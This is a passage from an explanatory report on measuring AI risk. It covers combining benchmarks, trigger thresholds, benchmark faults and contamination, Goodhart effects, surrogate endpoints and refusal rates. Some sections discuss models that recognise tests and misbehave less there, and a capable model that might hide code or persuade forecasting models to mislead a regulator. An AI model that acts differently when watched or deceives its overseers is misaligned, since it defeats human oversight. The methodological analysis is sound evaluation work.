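Fleet B has half as many injury crashes as fleet A, but more than twice as many per mile. It looks better on disengagements, perhaps only because its drivers are slower to intervene. Disengagements also depend on how difficult the roads are, and they can no longer be counted once a company removes the driver, which is when the public most needs to know whether the car is safe.

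The crash rates measure harm most directly, but four crashes are too few to show that fleet B is worse. Near-collisions are common enough to show a clear difference between the fleets. But to use them as a proxy, researchers would have to show that fleets with more near-collisions later have more crashes. A car that brakes hard whenever it is unsure may have many near-collisions and few crashes.

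Incident databases complement crash rates but can't replace them, because incident counts don't adjust for miles driven. In the May–July batch of the AI Incident Database, at least six entries involve Waymo robotaxis and two involve those of its competitor Zoox. Waymo could still have had fewer recorded incidents per mile if it drove more than three times as far over the period that the entries cover. But the database also includes events that a crash rate would miss, such as a Waymo car reportedly blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

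Comparisons with human drivers also have to account for the share of crashes that gets recorded. Suppose people and robotaxis both have 10 minor crashes per million miles, but people report only 4 of theirs while the robotaxi company reports all 10. The robotaxis would appear 2.5 times as dangerous. Comparing only serious crashes avoids most of this problem, because few of them go unrecorded for either group.

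But serious crashes are rare. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death before the upper bound on its death rate fell to that level. The company would probably update its software many times before then, so the early miles might be weak evidence about the cars on the road by the end.

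## Combining indicators and setting the level that triggers action

Injury crashes, near-collisions and disengagements each show part of how safe a robotaxi fleet is, so a regulator would probably look at all of them. The case for using several indicators is stronger for most AI risks, because no single indicator predicts much. Combining indicators recovers less predictive skill the more their information overlaps.

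### What several weak indicators recover

Suppose that *k* indicators each have a correlation of *r* with the target and of *ρ* with one another. Rescale each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and give every model the average of its *k* values. The average product of this combined score and the target is still *r*, as it was for each indicator alone. But the variance of the combined score falls from 1 to (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *k*, because errors that the indicators don't share partly cancel out. Squaring *r* and dividing by this variance gives

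combined skill = *kr*² ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The table applies the formula to indicators that each have a correlation of 0.4 with the target.

| Number of indicators | *ρ* = 0.16 | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 21% |
| 10 | 66% | 35% | 22% |
| 20 | 79% | 37% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 40% | 23% |

Five indicators have triple the skill of one if the correlation between them (*ρ*) is 0.16, the value the product rule gives (0.4 × 0.4) when they have nothing in common except the target. If *ρ* is 0.7, five indicators have a skill of only 21%, and adding more barely improves this because skill cannot exceed *r*² ÷ *ρ*, where *r* is each indicator's correlation with the target.

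A weak indicator can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. If the first indicator has a correlation of 0.4, adding another of the same strength that correlates at 0.8 with the first would raise the skill from 16% to 18%. Adding an indicator with a correlation of only 0.25, but uncorrelated with the first, would raise it to 22%.

Averaging also assumes that a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another, which is often false of attacks. Suppose an attack needs three skills. A model that scores 90%, 90% and 0% on them has the same average as one that scores 60% on each, but only the second could carry out the attack alone. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, recommends listing the combinations of abilities that would be enough for an attack. A model poses the risk if it meets every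 requirement in at least one combination. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the requirements within each combination, and an OR gate joins the combinations.

### How much AI benchmarks repeat one another

Researchers have published enough scores to estimate *ρ* for AI benchmarks, and it is high. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is only a little higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for two from different categories (0.68).

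Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. The data covered 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Both papers use evaluations from the same company, so their results are not independent. Older studies of other models, which Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

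Some pairs that look like exceptions may share too few models to tell. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some pairs in that comparison share as few as five models, and if this pair does, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.87 to 0.89.

Benchmarks overlap partly because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on almost any test. When Zhu removed the release-date trend from every score, the leading factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also reports that when Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Benchmarks therefore probably overlap less among models of the same age. Each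 one may also predict the target less well, if part of its correlation with the target came from the same trend.

### What a composite index is good for

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken several benchmarks, and gives more credit for success on harder ones. Analysts can use it to compare models released years apart, even after older benchmarks have saturated.

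If every pair of the 41 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, their average would have about 1.36 times the skill of a single benchmark. For a target that each benchmark predicts with a correlation of 0.4, the average would explain 22% of the variance instead of 16%. The index is a steadier measure of general capability than any one test, but it provides far fewer than 41 independent pieces of evidence about a particular danger.

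Zhu tested how much a new benchmark adds by predicting each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other 11. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation. A summary with three underlying abilities instead of one explained 81%. That improvement was statistically significant with the methods that fitted best, but the plain average did better with a different family of methods.

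The small share of variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain may be the part that matters for risk assessment. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, weaker pattern in the scores behind the ECI. Models at one end were good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The essay gives two possible reasons why a single dimension still explains most of the variation. One deep ability may govern performance on every task, or the abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the essay treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities.

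If abilities are separate, a regulator who uses the ECI as an early filter could miss a model trained heavily on virology, because that training might barely move the index. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

### Learning the weights from past outcomes

Indicators differ in strength, so a plain average is rarely the best way to combine them. Economists have a method for finding better weights when the outcome takes years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and their short-term outcomes. The second records the same short-term outcomes and the long-term outcome, but doesn't need to record the treatment.

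The *surrogate index* is the long-term outcome predicted from all the early measurements together. Suppose an experiment with smaller school classes raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the records of other pupils, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

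The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing except recorded characteristics affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. Smaller classes break this assumption if they also teach persistence, which raises later earnings but not test scores.
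- *Comparability*: people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from records at three others. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate came close to the real nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

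The surrogacy assumption cannot be tested when no data set contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that the assumption fails if the treatment works through something nobody measured. A hidden cause that affects both the surrogate and the outcome can also mislead analysts. For example, people with more free time may use a website more both this week and next year, so this week's use predicts next year's even if increasing this week's use would have no lasting effect. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads analysts to overestimate long-term effects.

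Large websites are the best case for these methods, since they run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts, most from companies that run such sites. The early and late effects of a change are usually in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. One exception comes from Facebook, which switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years.

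The experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, and that an index learned from one kind of experiment works poorly for another. Many of their companies have too few relevant long experiments to learn the weights from those alone. They also found the confidence intervals too narrow, because the intervals don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

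Even with good data, combining indicators may improve prediction only modestly. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) combined three short-term measures using 307 past experiments on a recommendation system. Its method gives less weight to measures that overlap. The combination had an estimated correlation of 0.302 with the true long-term effect, compared with 0.258 for the best single measure. Skill, the square of the correlation, therefore rose from 6.7% to 9.1%.

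Analysts of AI risk seldom have even this much data. To learn weights for ransomware, they would need many models with known benchmark scores, known uplift and known losses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every recorded outcome is zero. Past records may also not be comparable with future cases, because next year's models and criminals' methods will be different. The method suits frequent harms that a developer can observe. A company could learn from its own records how an account's behaviour in the first week relates to fraud confirmed months later, then use that relation to judge a randomised test of a new safeguard.

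### Adding benchmarks or moving closer to the harm

When nobody can learn the weights, an analyst can instead measure something closer to the harm. In the ransomware chain, the assumed links imply a correlation of 0.12 between a benchmark score and harm, or a skill of 1.4%. Averaging an unlimited number of benchmarks that share nothing except real-task ability would measure that ability perfectly and raise the skill to 2.3%. One accurate measurement of uplift, which is closer to the harm, would have a skill of 9%.

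Uplift trials can lose their advantage over measures of ability if they are too small. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in their results reflects real differences between models. Their correlation with harm then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, no better than that of a perfect measure of ability. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. In large experiments, the best combination relied on measures closely tied to the long-term outcome, even if they were noisy. It shifted towards steadier but less closely tied measures when the experiments were small. A funder who can afford only a 20-person trial may do better to spend the money on a good test of a bottleneck skill.

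### When a warning justifies action

An indicator also needs a trigger, a level at which somebody must act. Where to set it depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. A *false alarm* is action against a harmless model, and a *miss* is a failure to act against a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, and let a miss cost *L* times as much as a false alarm. Acting costs 1 − *p* on average and not acting costs *pL*, so acting is cheaper when

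*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *L*)

The hypothetical practical exercise described earlier catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of models are dangerous, a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged model about 1.2%. If missing a dangerous model is 200 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, action is justified when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. Both flagged and unflagged models exceed that threshold, so action is justified whatever the test result.

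The next table shows the total loss that different rules would produce for 2,000 such models, counting one false alarm as one unit of loss. The two-test rules use a second test that is as accurate as the first.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Act if the test flags the model | 190 | 20 | 4,190 |
| Act on every model | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 |
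| Act if either test flags the model, with independent errors | 361 | 4 | 1,161 |
| Act if either test flags the model, but the second misses half of what the first misses | 361 | 10 | 2,361 |

Following the single test leads to more than twice the loss of ignoring it and acting on every model. Adding a second test makes following the tests the better choice if the two tests' errors are independent, because only 0.26% of the models that pass both are dangerous. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, 0.65% of the models that pass both are dangerous, and acting on every model again leads to less loss. Benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 may well miss many of the same dangerous models.

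A test can change a decision only if the probability of danger that triggers action lies between the probability after a clear result and the probability after a flag. For the practical exercise, this means a miss must be between about 2.4 and 85 times as bad as a false alarm. For the weaker knowledge quiz, the range is only 15 to 63. Below a test's range, even a flag doesn't justify action, and above it, action is justified even after a clear result.

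When the possible harm is catastrophic, a weak indicator is a poor basis for leaving out a safeguard. It is still useful for choosing which models get the more expensive tests first and for triggering inexpensive actions. If stronger monitoring costs a hundredth as much as delaying a release, it is worth starting at a much lower probability of harm, so one indicator may need different trigger levels for different actions.

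Both inputs to this calculation are judgements. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 200 times, the trigger rises to about 2% and the exercise can clear models. It can also clear them with the ratio still at 200 if fewer than about 2.2% of models are dangerous. Two regulators with the same test results could reasonably reach opposite decisions, so they should publish the ratio and the share of dangerous models they assumed.

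Some indicators produce a curve instead of a pass-or-fail result. Irregular recommends running tasks at several levels of difficulty, plotting the success rate at each level, and finding the difficulty at which it falls to a preset rate such as 10%. A low preset rate makes sense when an attacker can keep trying.

### Warning levels, margins and the time between tests

A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level will usually fire too late, because capability keeps growing between tests and safeguards take time to build. A *safety margin* is the distance between the level that would be dangerous and a lower *early-warning level* at which preparation must start. If ability doubles every *D* months, tests take place every *T* months and safeguards take *R* months to prepare, then

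early-warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((*T* + *R*) ÷ *D*)

This covers the worst case, in which a model falls just short of the warning level on one test and nobody tests again for *T* months.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. With tests every four months and four months to prepare safeguards, that length could double twice before the safeguards are ready, so the warning level has to be 10 hours. Testers may also underestimate the model. If better tools could double the length of the tasks it can complete, the warning level falls to 5 hours, and if the measurement itself could be off by a factor of two, it falls to 2.5 hours. The warning would then typically come 16 months before the danger, and many developers would regard it as a false alarm. Testing every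 two months instead of every four would raise the warning level from 2.5 to about 3.5 hours.

A margin in percentage points on a benchmark is much less dependable. On the S-shaped curve of item response theory, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 20% to 80% would raise a score of 80% to only 98.5%. A 20-point margin might therefore represent a few weeks of progress in the middle of the scale and more than a year near the top.

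The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new model can be much better than its predecessor as soon as its training ends. A calendar alone is therefore a poor guide to when to test. A rule can also require a test before every major release and whenever training compute has grown by a fixed factor since the last test.

### Delays when testers run out of money

Testers who lack money usually drop the hardest tasks first. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this affects the chance of noticing a dangerous model in time. The simulation uses METR's data on how long tasks take people, and assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months from 2025 to 2030. The simulated testers evaluate the newest system every three months.

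In that data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it. A full evaluation in the simulation covers tasks with success rates from 90% down to 10%. When the budget is too small, testers drop the hardest tasks first. Because the longest tasks cost so much, cutting the budget in half removes only about the last doubling in task length, and cutting it to a tenth removes a little over three doublings.

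Bova compared two ways of turning the results into a warning. One estimates the system's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, as METR does. The warning level was a time horizon of about two weeks of human work. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, which he considers close to usual practice. Both methods worked well with nearly full budgets. With tighter budgets, the weighted score triggered the warning late and was increasingly likely never to trigger it, while the fitted curve still triggered it on time.

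This is because, without the hardest tasks, even a very capable model can't collect enough points to reach the old warning score, whereas the curve can extend beyond the tasks that remain. But Bova simulated the results with the same kind of curve that the better method fits, and he kept its slope fixed although he found that it varied considerably in the real data. The simulation therefore favours the fitted curve, and extending a curve beyond the tested tasks is much riskier when nobody knows its shape.

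The assumed pace of progress is also out of date. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At seven months per doubling, ability grows by about a third between quarterly tests, but at 89 days it doubles.

### Triggering rules on forecasts

All of these triggers apply only after a model has shown some ability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes acting on predictions instead. He argues that demonstrated abilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody measured.

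Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans continue. A probability above a set level would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

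The forecasts would have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

Abaluck raises most of the objections himself, starting with whether AI forecasts are good enough. In his analysis of a public forecasting benchmark, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Human forecasts exist only for questions from July 2024, so he linked the two periods using models that answered questions in both. He would use superforecasters alongside the models until the models match them, and would check the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and minor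 security failures.

Success on those events may not carry over to catastrophes. This adds another link to the chain, and nobody can measure how strong it is. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 600 independent forecasts, with none of the events occurring, to show that events with a forecast probability of 0.5% are that rare.

Developers might hide information to avoid a pause. A capable model might also hide it, or persuade the forecasting models to mislead the regulator. Abaluck's proposed safeguards include using forecasting models from several makers without telling developers which ones, auditing regularly, and penalizing concealment, up to criminal liability. He concedes that entirely preventing models from hiding code is probably impossible. To protect developers' trade secrets, the forecasting models would run without network access and release only probabilities and sealed records.

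He leaves the trigger probability open. He writes that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action, but that a much smaller chance might too. He suggests that a regulator could combine several risks by using the largest probability, but this could hide a serious combined risk. Five independent disasters with a probability of 0.4% each would all fall below a trigger of 0.5%, although the chance of at least one is about 2%.

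A forecast that assumes development continues can show that something should change, but not which change would help. Abaluck notes that a regulator choosing a change needs to know how the risk would differ under each possible rule, and forecasts of those differences depend heavily on the details of the rule.

Learning from experience is also difficult. If a high forecast leads to a pause, the release it assumed never happens, and nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. The regulator could check only the forecasts too low to trigger action.

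## Keeping an indicator valid after it is adopted

A trigger works only while the indicator behind it still predicts its target, and that prediction can become less accurate after the trigger is set. Some causes lie in the test itself, such as errors in the answer key. Others include people training models towards a score and models detecting that they are being tested.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

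The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems described earlier, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

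They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the automated tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test looks for a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

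The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, so a score of 81% was much closer to the ceiling than it looked.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth 6 percentage points. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. This is *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for contamination on each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the solutions or descriptions. Evaluators who find an almost impossible question could keep it in the test, unscored, because solving it is a clear sign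 of contamination.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. The benchmark therefore makes both kinds of error, and its total score can't show which is larger. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

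OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

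Models must be passing some of the broken tasks, because the best model scored 80%, and no model could score much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. Lenient tests are one likely reason. They were the fault that engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Having experts write the problems does not prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, which left 338.

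Reviewers can often find a wrong answer key by looking for questions where several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a problem whose published statement contained an error, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. OpenAI notes that better models have made this checking much easier. Reviewers should also check a random sample of passes, or they will find only the errors that lower scores.

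Correcting a benchmark can also set off a trigger based on the old scores, even though no model has improved. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, reports that the corrected version raised scores across the board but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

### When the leading models tie

Even a benchmark without errors can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure this. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the gap's standard error:

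*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ standard error

saturation index = *e*^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

The label depends heavily on how many questions a benchmark is assumed to have. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 81% and the fifth scores 78%. The standard error of the difference is then about 12 percentage points and the index is 0.94, which they call very high saturation. If all 500 questions count, the standard error is 2.6 points and the index is 0.25, which they call low. Akhtar and colleagues found that this choice hardly changes the order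 of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92), but that only 18% keep the same label.

Models can also tie at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. The benchmark may become useful again when a better kind of model appears, so an analyst should check whether the top models are near the ceiling before replacing the benchmark. That ceiling may be well below 100%, as it is for SWE-bench Verified.

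*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the usual response to saturation, which is to retire the benchmark and write a harder one. A saturated test of a dangerous skill can't show which model is more dangerous, but its final result still matters as a risk indicator because it shows that no leading model can be cleared on the grounds that it fails the test.

### When people aim at the score

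In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of it in 2018. The table gives a symptom and a repair for each.

| Type | How the link breaks | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | The winner does worse on a second test | Retest, and pull predictions towards the average |
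| Extremal | Scores move beyond the range in which anyone tested the link | The link weakens or reverses among top scorers | Measure the link again among the leading models |
| Causal | Somebody raises the score in a way that does not affect the target | The score changes but measures closer to the harm do not | Test the change on a measure closer to the harm |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Scores rise faster on public questions than on hidden ones | Use hidden questions and independent testers |

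The regressional type is the mildest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the released version's score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with real safety, that version's real safety will typically be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average, half the apparent gain.

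The other types can remove the benefit entirely or make things worse. For example, a model whose code has few security flaws usually writes code carefully. But a developer who trains a model hard to eliminate flaws may get one that writes hardly any code.

Developers can also raise many safety scores simply by making a model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives that name to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The researchers combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, and this score explained about 71% of the variation in the benchmarks. They then calculated its rank correlation with various safety benchmarks.

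The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Both test how well a model's answers satisfy people, and both are often treated as measures of alignment. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.62. Ren and colleagues count only correlations below 0.40 as low.

They point out that capability benchmarks have an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another, which makes the two alignment tests look like ordinary capability tests. But this comparison is slightly unfair because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. A combined score that explains 71% of the variation correlates at roughly √0.71, or 0.84, with a typical benchmark in it. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that figure, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena would be about 0.31 to 0.81. The sample also ranges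 from very small models to large ones, which tends to strengthen correlations. Vaccaro and colleagues cited the finding in 2026 but did not test it on newer models.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores rise with capability, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. But a higher score is then poor evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A regulator could also subtract the score that capability alone predicts. If a developer's safety score rises from 60 to 74 with a new model, but equally capable models usually score 70, only 4 of the 14 points need another explanation. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

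### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this *evaluation awareness* rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to take covert actions against their instructions.

A falling rate of misbehaviour is then hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of the tests, testers will see it misbehave in 9.8% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see it misbehave in 7.9%. The model appears to have improved by almost a fifth, although it would behave just as badly in real use. If it recognised 90% of the tests, the observed rate would be 1%.

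A model's awareness that it is being tested also weakens the evidence from runs without misbehaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 independent runs without misbehaviour give an upper bound of 0.3% on the misbehaviour rate. If the model recognised 90% of those runs as tests, only the other 100 provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 3%. Even 3% may be too low, because testers usually detect awareness from a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

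A bad score is still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test would probably also misbehave elsewhere. To judge how far to trust a good score, testers can report results separately for runs with and without signs of test awareness. They can also build tests from records of ordinary use and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. A score that gets worse as the tests become more realistic is a sign that earlier scores were too good.

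### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

A benchmark that predicts harm well can still be misleading about whether a safeguard works, even if the benchmark has no faults, nobody trains towards it and no model recognises it. Medicine has studied this problem for decades. Waiting to see whether patients die is slow, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

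In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, or to a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra beats that had predicted death. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

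The statistician Ross Prentice had published criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. In their usual form, they require that

- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the treatment affects the final outcome;
- the surrogate is related to the final outcome;
- once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. The heart drugs failed it because patients who took them were more likely to die than patients with the same heart rhythm who did not take them.

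Yin and colleagues point out that even this criterion doesn't rule out the *surrogate paradox*, as with the hypothetical drug described earlier, which made a regular heartbeat more common but good outcomes rarer.

They derive a condition that excludes the paradox when the treatment acts only through the surrogate. The surrogate's effect on the outcome must be larger than a threshold, which researchers can calculate without knowing the outcome under the new treatment. In the heartbeat example, two shares of patients add up to the threshold:

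7% with an irregular heartbeat on the drug + 30% with both a regular heartbeat and a good outcome without it = 37%

A regular heartbeat raised the chance of a good outcome by only 30 percentage points, so researchers could not have ruled out harm just by knowing that both links were positive.

Another approach is to compare many treatments. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of association between a surrogate, such as the time until a cancer returns, and survival. At the individual level, patients whose cancer takes longer to return may live longer. At the trial level, treatments that delay the cancer's return more may also extend life more. The trial-level association is the better guide to a new treatment, but estimating it requires trials that measured both the surrogate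 and survival.

Regulators often accept much less. *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2024) reviewed 47 cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the health service in England and Wales should fund. Eighteen of the appraisals used surrogate endpoints, with 37 such endpoints in total.

| Evidence given for the surrogate | Number of surrogates |
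|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

Only 6 of the 37 had a stated measure of association with the final outcome, and only 2 had a numerical prediction of how much the treatment would improve that outcome. NICE still recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use and two more for a special cancer fund. The count of 6 somewhat understates the evidence, because some appraisals cited papers that contained a correlation but did not repeat the figure themselves. Germany's equivalent body is stricter. It recommends that the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval exceed 0.85.

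One of the two numerical predictions, for a melanoma drug, used a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a meaningful effect on the final outcome. A reduction of at least 23% in the rate of relapse or death would predict longer survival, and in the trial the drug reduced that rate by 43%.

### Testing refusal rates as a surrogate

The same criteria apply to refusal rates if the safeguard is the treatment, the refusal rate is the surrogate, and the final outcome is how often people succeed at a harmful task with the model's help. Developers routinely show that a safeguard raises the refusal rate, which meets the first criterion. Checking the second requires an uplift trial. Red-teaming alone isn't enough because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could do anything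 with it.

Comparing models could easily suggest that the third criterion holds when it does not. A careful developer may train its models to refuse more and also watch for suspicious accounts. Models that refuse more would then be involved in less harm, even if the refusals themselves prevented none.

The last criterion is likely to fail, because attackers can rephrase their requests. The following **invented** results are for four safeguards, each tested in an uplift trial that used a harmless task in place of a dangerous one.

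| Safeguard | Rise in refusal rate | Fall in participants' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 40 points | 1 point |
| More refusal training | 50 points | 2 points |
| A separate filter on requests | 20 points | 8 points |
| Closing suspicious accounts | 0 points | 6 points |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.76. A developer who chose the safeguard with the largest rise in refusals would choose one of the least effective. Four safeguards are too few to establish a pattern, but the same comparison with enough safeguards would show whether refusal rates are a valid surrogate. Developers could then also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest rise in refusals that predicts a real fall in uplift.

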